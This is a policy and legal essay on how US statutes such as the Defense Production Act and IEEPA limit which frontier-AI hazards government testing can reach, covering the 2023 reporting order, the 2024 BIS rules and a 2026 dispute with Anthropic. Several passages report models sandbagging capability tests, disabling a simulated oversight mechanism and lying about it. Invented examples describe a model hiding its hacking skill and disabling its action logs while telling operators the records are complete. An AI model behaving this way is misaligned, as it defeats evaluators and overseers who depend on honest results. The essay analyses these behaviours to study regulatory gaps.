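# How the choice of legal authority shapes which AI hazards get evaluated

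## What a law lets an AI evaluation look for

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers evaluate their own models, and governments increasingly want to be involved, especially for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a model might help an attacker break into a power company's network or help a novice develop a biological weapon. It might also act in ways its developer cannot control. A government that wants to see test results or run its own tests needs either the developer's consent or a law that lets it require access.

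In the United States, a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute. The president can direct agencies by executive order, but an order cannot add to what the statutes and the Constitution already allow. Every compulsory test therefore needs a legal authority, meaning the statute or constitutional power the government body relies on. Each statute also covers only certain kinds of harm, called its recognized harms, and the agency may act only on those. For example, a food safety agency can ask a cannery for its temperature records but has no authority over its computer passwords.

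As of December 2026, no general federal statute covers the safety of frontier AI. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) noted the lack of a comprehensive AI law in February, and Congress has not passed one since. On August 3, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means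 for AI Policy*, 2026) think a federal standard could follow. Any bill would still have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

Presidents have therefore used borrowed authorities, which are legal authorities written for another purpose and applied to AI. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report test results. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls in a letter to the developer Anthropic.

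### The stock of existing laws

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined how much a president could do with existing laws alone. They measured each law against an ambitious goal they called AI Oversight, in which the government would track and license both the hardware for frontier models and the making of the models, and license their release to others. The table gives their judgment, as of July 2024, of how likely the government was to use each law towards that goal. They considered the laws in the first five rows particularly promising.

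| Authority | What the law is for | Likelihood of use for AI oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | Industrial supply for national defense | Information-gathering powers already in use; other parts reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Exports of goods, software and data with military uses | Already in use; more use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Foreign threats to security, foreign policy or the economy | Already in use; more use possible |
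| Conditions on federal funding | Terms for federal contracts and grants | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practices in commerce | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Control of radio stations and devices in war or emergency | Unlikely |
| Foreign investment review | Security risks from foreign investors | Unlikely directly; could help |
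| Atomic Energy Act | Secrecy of nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| Copyright and antitrust law | Copying; anticompetitive conduct | Unlikely directly; could help |
| Biological and chemical weapons statutes; Federal Select Agent Program | Weapons, and access to dangerous agents and toxins | Unlikely |

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* concludes that current laws could not together provide full oversight. A licensing program for a transformative technology would almost certainly need new legislation, and the paper argues that in the vast majority of cases the executive should not create one without Congress. The individual laws also have gaps. A company can avoid funding conditions by turning down the money. Export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has already published. IEEPA exempts "informational materials",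 and it is unsettled whether that includes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The paper also cites commentators who consider the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices an "awkward tool" against weapons risks.

The statutes on biological and chemical weapons rank last in the table, even though these weapons are among the gravest things a model might help someone make. The statutes punish people who knowingly develop such weapons or help to do so, and a company whose model is good at virology has no such purpose. The Defense Production Act ranks first largely because its key term, "national defense", can be read broadly, and Congress has repeatedly widened the definition. That breadth makes the act useful to a president who wants to move quickly, but also open to challenge in court.

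The ranking is about tracking and licensing, so it does not directly show which tests a law would support. The dangers Bullock and colleagues open with are still suggestive. They are weapons in the hands of terrorists or hostile states, mass misinformation and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and in all of them a person uses the model to do harm. None of the examples involves a model acting against its own developer.

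### How courts limit a borrowed power

A company that objects to a government demand can sue, and the court must then decide what the statute means. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now interpret the statute themselves. Congress can still leave a matter to an agency's discretion, but judges decide whether it did so and how much discretion it gave. If the Commerce Department believes that a statute about industrial capacity covers a chatbot's honesty, a court may find that reading persuasive but does not have to accept it.

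A second limit is the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear permission from Congress before they let the executive claim a power of "vast economic and political significance". The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has left open both what counts as vast and whether the doctrine strictly requires Congress to speak clearly or is just one aid among others in reading a statute.

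The tariff case of February 2026 shows that these limits have force and that the law around them is unsettled. President Trump had relied on IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate … importation" in an emergency, to impose tariffs that brought in more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the act authorizes no tariffs. The six disagreed about why, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains. Justice Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence, quoted in Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law*, that a president who claims an extraordinary power "must identify clear statutory authority" for it. Others in the majority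 thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The Regulatory Review concluded that the major questions doctrine now "appears more tenuous".

For AI testing, the ruling's result probably matters more than how strong the major questions doctrine remains. Six justices, for different reasons, declined to find a large new power in a short phrase of an emergency law. Requiring a handful of developers to file test reports is a much smaller step than imposing $200 billion in tariffs, and might not count as a major question. Requiring a license for every frontier release would come much closer. In either case, a government lawyer who expects a judge to interpret the statute independently has good reason to keep each demand close to the harm the statute names. The law could therefore narrow an evaluation even if no company sues.

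### The hazards, and two kinds of test

Identifying what such narrowing leaves out requires a list of hazards that does not come from any statute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

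Malicious use, or misuse, means that a person employs the model to do harm. The main cases here are cyberattacks and CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or hazards. The evidence for misuse is fairly concrete. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Systemic risks are the wider social harms, such as lost jobs or people's growing dependence on AI for their judgments. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

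Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. The Safety Report uses that term only for severe cases, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It judged that current systems were not capable of this, since agents still failed on long tasks and lost track of their progress. But the report relied on evidence published before December 2025, and it also found that the time agents can work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace the time more than triples in a year, so the judgment is already dated.

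Model deception is behavior that misleads a model's developers, operators or testers. It is a malfunction, and it can also hide other hazards. It has little in common with consumer deception, the legal term for a company's misleading statement, omission or practice toward its customers.

Evaluations of these hazards come in two kinds. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one on Mythos, an Anthropic model, and found that the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack takes people about 20 hours. A behavior test looks at what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In one test, researchers gave models a goal to reach "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements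 about it when the researchers confronted them.

Evaluating misuse mainly requires capability tests, because the bad intent comes from a person. Evaluating loss of control requires testing both capability and inclination, because the model must be able to escape oversight and inclined to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the setting as a factor in loss of control, meaning the access and permissions that people give the system.

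Tests of capability and tests of behavior are hard to separate in practice. Some models score lower than usual on capability tests after researchers tell them that a high score would restrict their deployment. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its working notes the idea of degrading its own performance to avoid detection. A low score on a hacking test may therefore mean that the model is bad at hacking or that it deliberately underperformed, and evaluators can find out which only by testing its behavior. So even a government concerned only with cyberattacks has a reason to look for model deception.

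### Five questions to put to a law

Whether it may do so depends on the wording of its authority. Five questions cover most of what matters in that wording, and they apply equally to trade statutes and laws written for AI.

1. Which harm does the law recognize? Under IEEPA, for instance, the threat must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States.
2. What triggers it? The trigger is the event that brings a law into play, such as an export, a sale or an injury to a consumer. A federal cybersecurity official can open one emergency fund only after finding that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", a condition that Ball and Frazier hope a worrying test result could meet.
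3. Whom does it bind? Contract conditions, for example, reach only the companies that take federal contracts, and perhaps the firms they deal with.
4. What may the agency demand?
5. Which agency applies it? Staff trained to spot false advertising will not readily design a test for weapons knowledge, even where their statute might allow one.

People use "mandatory testing" for at least four different powers. The first is a duty to run tests. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires certain developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, though El Filali and Bedar observe that the act gives little detail about what those evaluations should contain. The second, a duty to report tests already run, is weaker. In his 2023 order, Biden asked for the results of red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model fail or do harm.

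Government access to the model lets officials choose the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, has such access to leading models, but only because the developers agree to it. The last power is the power to stop a release. The Commerce Department has a version of this for exports, as it can tell a company by letter that a particular shipment now needs a license. Bullock and colleagues describe a letter sent to the chipmaker NVIDIA in August 2022 that took effect immediately for certain chips bound for China and Russia.

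A law that grants one of these powers does not automatically grant the others. Under a reporting duty, the developer chooses the tests, so a developer that never checked whether its model hides abilities has nothing to report about that. Officials can use the power to stop a release without any test. The letter to NVIDIA, for example, was based on officials' belief that there was a risk of military use.

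The distinction also explains much of an apparent disagreement among lawyers about the act. Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against the 2023 reporting duty "legally dubious", although they thought the duty unusual for peacetime. Ball and Frazier, writing in May 2026 while the Trump administration was considering a review system for new models, called the same statute an unlikely basis for compulsory vetting. Under a reporting duty, developers provide information about a model, and the act has long let the government collect information from industry, whereas vetting would require them to hand over the model itself.

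### An invented model under a narrow law

Suppose a company builds a model with three faults. First, it writes working attack code. Second, it hides this ability from testers. It solves 9 of 40 hacking tasks when told that a high score will delay its release, but 31 when the same tasks look like ordinary work. Third, it falsely tells customers that it has checked their software for flaws, while the company's advertising promises that it always checks. Suppose also that the only available law covers one harm, use by a foreign military. Under that law, the Commerce Department may demand the results of any tests that bear on this harm when a company offers a model abroad.

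The law clearly covers the attack code, since a foreign army could use it. The company truthfully reports a score of 9 out of 40, and the official who reads the file concludes that the model is mediocre at hacking.

The hiding is harder to fit under this law. Model deception is not a recognized harm here, because a model that misleads its own developer does not help a foreign army. The official can argue that nobody can judge a model's military value from a score the model itself has pushed down, so checking for hiding is part of measuring the attack code. That seems right, but the argument covers only the attack code and would not let the official ask whether the model also switches off monitoring software. And because this law covers only tests already run, the argument helps only if the company has made the comparison itself. With access to the model, the official's own staff could have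 found the gap between 9 and 31 in an afternoon.

The Commerce official can do nothing about the false assurances to customers, because they are consumer deception, which a different agency handles under a different statute.

This law does not forbid the company from running the missing tests or voluntarily showing the results to the government. A narrow law explains a gap in testing only if the developer would not have filled the gap without being asked. For real companies, we need evidence to determine whether they would have.

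If the company doesn't sell the model but gives it to its own engineers, an arrangement known as internal deployment, there is no offer abroad to trigger the department's authority. The department then cannot demand even the 9 out of 40, although a model that hides its abilities is running on the company's own servers with whatever access and permissions the engineers have given it.

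## Defense production law: the 2023 reporting order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report to the federal government when they were training a large AI model or planning to train one. Companies had to report even if they did not intend to export, sell or release the model.

### The Act and its information power

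Three of the Act's original seven titles remain. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies for industrial capacity. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). One of these powers, section 705, lets the president gather information and was the main legal basis for the reporting duty.

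All of these powers serve the "national defense", which the Act defines to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, some aid to foreign countries and "any directly related activity". Presidents of both parties have used this broad definition. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced $42 million under the Act for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes this "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

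The harm the Act covers is, roughly, that American industry may fail to supply what the country's defense needs. An AI hazard therefore counts under the Act if the government can connect it to that supply. The Act does not list injuries the way a safety law might.

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect records, premises and property, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. In practice, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used the section to survey particular industries about topics such as employment, finances and supply chains. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that one such survey will ask roughly 500 manufacturing entities what holds back 3D printing in defense production. Before Biden's order,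 BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These are, in short, large general-purpose models that could also do serious damage. Biden's stated aim was the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This describes safety as a quality of something the country needs a supply of, which suits a statute about production.

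The companies had to report on three matters, and to keep doing so:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the models performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was. (The same section has provisions on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but those rest on a different statute.)

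Nobody can know what a model can do before it is trained, so Biden set an interim threshold in computing power. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, though real training runs are less efficient and take longer.

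A computing threshold is easy to apply because a company knows roughly how much computing power it is about to buy, but computing power is only a proxy for danger. A developer that found a way to build an equally capable model with half the computing power could fall below the threshold and not have to report it. Presumably for this reason, the order required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly.

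### Deception in the definition, but not in the list

The order also defined a dual-use foundation model by what it can do. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, automatically discovering and exploiting software flaws, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

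The 2023 order, which rested on a Korean War supply statute, mentioned both loss of control and model deception. A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing its dangerous abilities.

The definition only identifies which models matter. A separate passage listed the test results that companies had to hand over until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had written guidance on red-teaming. That list does not match the one in the definition.

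| Hazard | Example in the definition | Named in the interim list of test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, for non-state actors |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Evading human control through deception | Yes | No |
| Self-replication or propagation | No | Yes |
| Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | No | Yes |

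Self-replication, where a model copies itself to other machines, is clearly related to loss of control, and the use of tools to influence events may be too. The interim list therefore covered more than misuse, but a company could satisfy it without reporting whether its model misleads the people who test it.

It is tempting to blame the statute for this omission, and I think the table shows that this would be a mistake.

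The interim list also omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which clearly concern the national defense, so its drafters were choosing among hazards that the Act could cover.

Another part of the order supports this reading. Biden told the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating AI models, which should cover at least nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats. That work did not rest on section 705, and its list of threats also omits deception.

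The definition also covers only capability, meaning whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks. A developer checking whether its model met the third example would run a capability test and might never learn how the model tends to behave.

### Reports, but not tests

The interim duty covered only the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so the developer still chose the tests. The permanent duty would have covered performance in "relevant" red-teaming based on NIST's guidance, so NIST could have widened the subject matter considerably. The order's definition of red-teaming would have allowed this because it includes searching for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". But section 4.2 does not plainly order a company to run a test.

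The Commerce Department did not propose using section 705 to run tests itself, though the section's power to inspect "property" could support an argument for doing so. Model weights are arguably property, and putting questions to a model is arguably a way of inspecting it. But testing would go well beyond sending out questionnaires, and a judge reading the statute independently might well conclude that Congress had factory visits in mind.

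Section 705 does not allow the department to delay or forbid a release. A company that reported alarming results could have released the model the next day without breaching the reporting duty. The closest thing to a power to stop a release is in Title I, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* describes how a president might in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work over dangerous models. The paper calls this use of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

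### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the reporting duty quarterly. A company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a large enough cluster during the quarter, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

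BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to require about 5,000 hours of work a year from them in total. It kept the threshold for general models and planned a separate survey for biological ones.

The questions had to address the three matters in Biden's order and a fourth that was not on the order's list: "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or risks that concern national security. That wording is broad enough for questions about deception. Under the interim list, the invented company whose model hides its skill at hacking could report only the low score of 9 out of 40. Under the fourth topic, an official could ask whether anyone had checked if the model was hiding its ability. If nobody had, "no" would be a complete and truthful answer, but the official would then know that the score was unreliable.

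BIS also had to explain what all this had to do with defense production, and it gave four reasons:

1. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI. The government must know who is building the most capable models to judge whether the defense industry will have enough of them.
2. Products that contain these models may behave unpredictably and cause accidents. The government therefore needs to know how developers have trained and tested them.
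3. Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, so the government needs to know how well its developer protects it.
4. Foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons. The defense industry has to prepare for this, and for that purpose the government needs the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

The four hazards from the interim list, including self-replication, appear under the last reason. That is a slightly odd place for self-replication, because a model may copy itself without an adversary's help. The second reason fits loss of control much better. An army cannot rely on a guidance system that behaves well only during acceptance tests, and a supplier that has not checked for this problem cannot vouch for its product. On that argument, testing a model for deception is an ordinary part of checking the quality of a defense supply.

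A weakness of this argument is that it ties the importance of deception to the possibility that the military might buy the model. A developer could reply that it has no defense customers, or that it is testing a research model it will never sell. BIS could answer that the first reason covers the whole industry, since the government wants to know what models exist before it decides which ones it needs. That seems good enough for a survey, but it would be a weaker basis for detailed questions about how a company's internal research model behaves toward the company's own engineers.

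### What the government collected

On January 26, 2024, before proposing the rule and two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule confirms that BIS collected information this way. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only additions and changes under the rule.

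The survey may have produced fewer test results than the Commerce Department's announcements suggested. In September 2024, BIS wrote that the computing threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Companies therefore probably could have reported little about models above the threshold in January beyond plans and security measures, because they could not red-team models they had not yet trained. Outsiders cannot check this because Section 705 forbids the government from publishing the answers unless the president finds that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense.

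The rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110 that day (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Another order told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The same Congressional Research Service report describes Executive Order 14409, Trump's own 2026 order on frontier models.

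None of this changed the statute. The reporting duty ended because a new president did not want it. BIS's general authority to run industrial surveys comes from a 2012 executive order that was still in use in 2026, so the Commerce Department could have kept asking AI developers about their tests after January 2025, on the same legal basis as its questions about 3D printing.

### Objections to the reporting duty

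Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups argued that the duty was unlawful. One objection was that the Act is about production, not restriction. This would be a serious argument against a licensing scheme, but section 4.2 did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

Critics also said that AI was not a national emergency, but section 705 does not require one. It requires only that the information be necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. Even Title I, a far stronger power, does not currently depend on a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes a House bill, H.R. 7688, that would add this condition to Title I, which would be unnecessary if the law already contained it.

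The objection to continuous reporting is harder to dismiss. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, which otherwise defends the duty, calls this unusual. It also cites President George H. W. Bush's 1992 complaint that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. A president's remark does not bind a court, and the section's language on requiring reports and record-keeping contains no time limit. BIS also made the practical argument that an old snapshot of a fast-moving industry is of little use to policymakers.

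A court would probably have accepted quarterly reports on training plans and existing tests. It is less clear whether it would have accepted the open-ended fourth topic, because BIS could have used it to ask about almost anything. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later.

### The 2026 threat to use Title I

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the same Act for a different purpose. Anthropic's contract to sell its Claude models to the Pentagon ruled out their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In a January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called for language allowing "any lawful use" in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

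Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, published the day after the meeting, took the threat to refer to Title I. Title I contains two different powers. The first lets the government get a product that a company already sells before other customers do, and the Pentagon uses it routinely. The second lets the government make a company accept a contract and lets the president allocate goods and services on conditions he chooses. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, and its limits are largely untested.

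Much depends on what counts as a new product. If Hegseth wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that it offers no such product to anyone, and the regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, the result would look much more like a new product, and the demand would also raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how to train its models.

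As Rozenshtein points out, Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all, because the government had already used it to collect information from AI developers. Republicans had called the order's reporting requirements overreach, and Hegseth was now threatening something far more coercive.

Hegseth's threat was meant to get the model with fewer restrictions, and neither version of the demand would have required anyone to test how Claude behaved without them. In principle, Title I could also help with evaluation. An agency could place a priority order for access to a model and have its own staff test it, which section 705 does not clearly allow. But a priority order would give the testers only the product that other customers get. To test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, they would need the broader power, and would face the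 same dispute about new products that Anthropic could have raised.

### Whether the Act still applies

The Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. Congress missed the September 30, 2025 expiry date and extended the Act that November to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026.

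The next extension came in a stopgap spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August 2 text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended the Act to December 11, 2026. The Congressional Record shows that the version sent to the House still had a division of such extensions. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and it became law in early September. The pipeline money in October also suggests that the administration considered the Act in force.

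H.R. 7688 would renew the Act until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

If the Act lapses on December 11, section 705 will lapse too, removing the legal basis for any new survey of AI developers under the Act. Section 708 is one of a few provisions with no expiry date. It lets companies, with the president's approval, make voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense, and it gives them a defense against antitrust suits. AI developers could use such an agreement to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities or to adopt common safety standards, and they could include tests for deception if they all agreed.

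## Emergency economic powers: the 2024 cloud-computing rule

Executive Order 14110 also dealt with foreign companies that train large models on rented American computers. President Biden based this part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which presidents mostly use for economic sanctions. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a sufficiently large model.

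### Three conditions for using the Act

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* sets three conditions.

1. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. He may use the Act's powers only against that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration.
2. The threat must have its source wholly or substantially outside the United States.
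3. With minor exceptions, the president may act only on dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A Texas company's sale of software to a customer in Brazil qualifies. The same sale to a customer in Ohio normally does not.

A president who meets these conditions may investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit the dealing. He may also require anyone to report "complete information" about it under oath, before, during or after the event, and to hand over contracts, letters and other papers. A person who willfully violates an order under the Act faces up to 20 years in prison.

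### What cloud companies would have reported

The cloud rule rests on a national emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over "malicious cyber-enabled activities" carried out or directed from abroad. On January 19, 2021, President Trump used that emergency to order identity checks at cloud companies, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's 2023 order added the reports on AI training.

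The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required every American company that rents out computing power, storage or networks to collect basic details about its customers and verify the identity of the foreign ones. The company would have had to verify an American customer only if a foreigner took a large stake in the account or the customer resold it to a foreigner.

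A cloud company would also have had 15 days to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a covered model. The report would contain:

- the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses;
- the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip;
- the security measures protecting the model weights, and any serious breach in the previous four years.

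The list does not include test results. BIS could have asked follow-up questions about risks to national security, and an official might have used one to ask how the model had performed in red-teaming. That question would have gone to the cloud company, which knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but normally does not know how the customer's model behaves.

IEEPA probably did not require BIS to leave test results out of the reports. The Act lets the president demand complete information from "any person", so BIS could have required cloud companies to collect test results from foreign customers as a condition of service. BIS even asked the public what else the reports should contain. The drafters seem to have wanted to track who was training which models, which did not require evaluations.

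### How an emergency about hacking shaped the rule

The 2015 emergency had a much stronger effect on which models and which people the rule covered. The rule covered models with abilities that "could be used to aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". BIS gave examples such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing passwords, choosing targets, spreading disinformation and controlling hacked machines remotely. Its examples did not include model deception or biological weapons, although Biden's order named biological weapons in its own definition of a dangerous model. Disinformation is the closest example to model deception, but it involves a person using the model to mislead the public, and the model need not mislead its developer.

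BIS planned to identify covered models by technical conditions, possibly including the amount of computing power. A large model could meet these conditions whatever it was good at, so a foreign laboratory training a model for virology might well have appeared in a report. The report would have given BIS the laboratory's address and the size of the training run, but no information about the virology work.

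The restriction to foreigners comes from IEEPA itself. A president could have added biological weapons by declaring a second emergency, for instance over weapons programs abroad, but no declaration would allow the use of IEEPA against a hazard that arises entirely inside the United States.

### Two models with the same behavior

Suppose a company in Lisbon rents servers from an American cloud provider and trains a model that is very good at breaking into networks. On long tasks, the model switches off the software that records its actions, then tells its operators the records are complete. A company in Ohio rents identical servers from the same provider and trains a model with the same abilities and behavior, which it uses only for its own engineering work. Both models are large enough to meet BIS's technical conditions.

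The provider would have to report the Lisbon company's training run. BIS would then know that the model exists and whom to ask about it, but not that the model disables its records. The provider would report nothing about the Ohio company because it is American, even though that company's model could do the same damage to the same power station.

The rule's trigger was the training run, so coverage did not depend on whether a company released its model. The rule would have covered the Lisbon model even if nobody outside the company ever used it. Selling the Ohio model to every household in America would not have given the provider anything to report.

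A government lawyer might try to bring the Ohio model under the Act by arguing that a Canadian shareholder gives a foreign national an interest in the model. Even if a court accepted this, the threat would still come from Ohio rather than from abroad. The lawyer could answer that foreign spies might steal the weights. That risk would be a reasonable basis for asking how the company protects the weights, but a poor one for asking whether the model lies to the company's engineers.

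IEEPA is better suited to loss of control when the model is foreign. If the Lisbon company sold subscriptions in the United States, the danger that its model might escape control would come from abroad, and each sale would involve a foreign interest. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggests that a president could make such sales conditional on safety measures. It also suggests requiring American developers to undergo safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. Unlike the cloud rule, this would make testing mandatory. It could also benefit American users, since a developer that sells the same model everywhere would be testing the one they use.

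Such a condition would still have to address a foreign threat, and a developer could avoid it by keeping the model in-house. Controls on transactions can also miss models that anyone can download for free because, as Massey (2025) points out in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, using open-source software requires no transaction.

### What became of the rule

The public comment period closed on April 29, 2024, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly and ineffective, and urged the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order behind them. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* supported the checks but advised BIS to delay requiring reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Without such rules,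 a foreign developer who wanted to avoid the reports could presumably rent servers in an allied country.

When Trump rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025, he also ended its instruction to collect reports on AI training. The identity checks rest mainly on his own 2021 order, which the rescission did not affect. BIS appears never to have issued a final rule on either. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Cloud companies therefore never had to file the training reports.

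### Whether weights or outputs are "informational materials"

IEEPA does not let a president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". This exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, applies regardless of format, and its examples include films, phonograph records, CD-ROMs and news feeds. It does not protect exports that the government already controls under certain other laws, including some export controls meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

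The cloud rule largely avoided this exemption because it dealt with renting computers. A requirement to evaluate a model before selling it abroad could not avoid the exemption so easily. If the exemption covers the model, a president cannot use IEEPA to impose that requirement on the sale.

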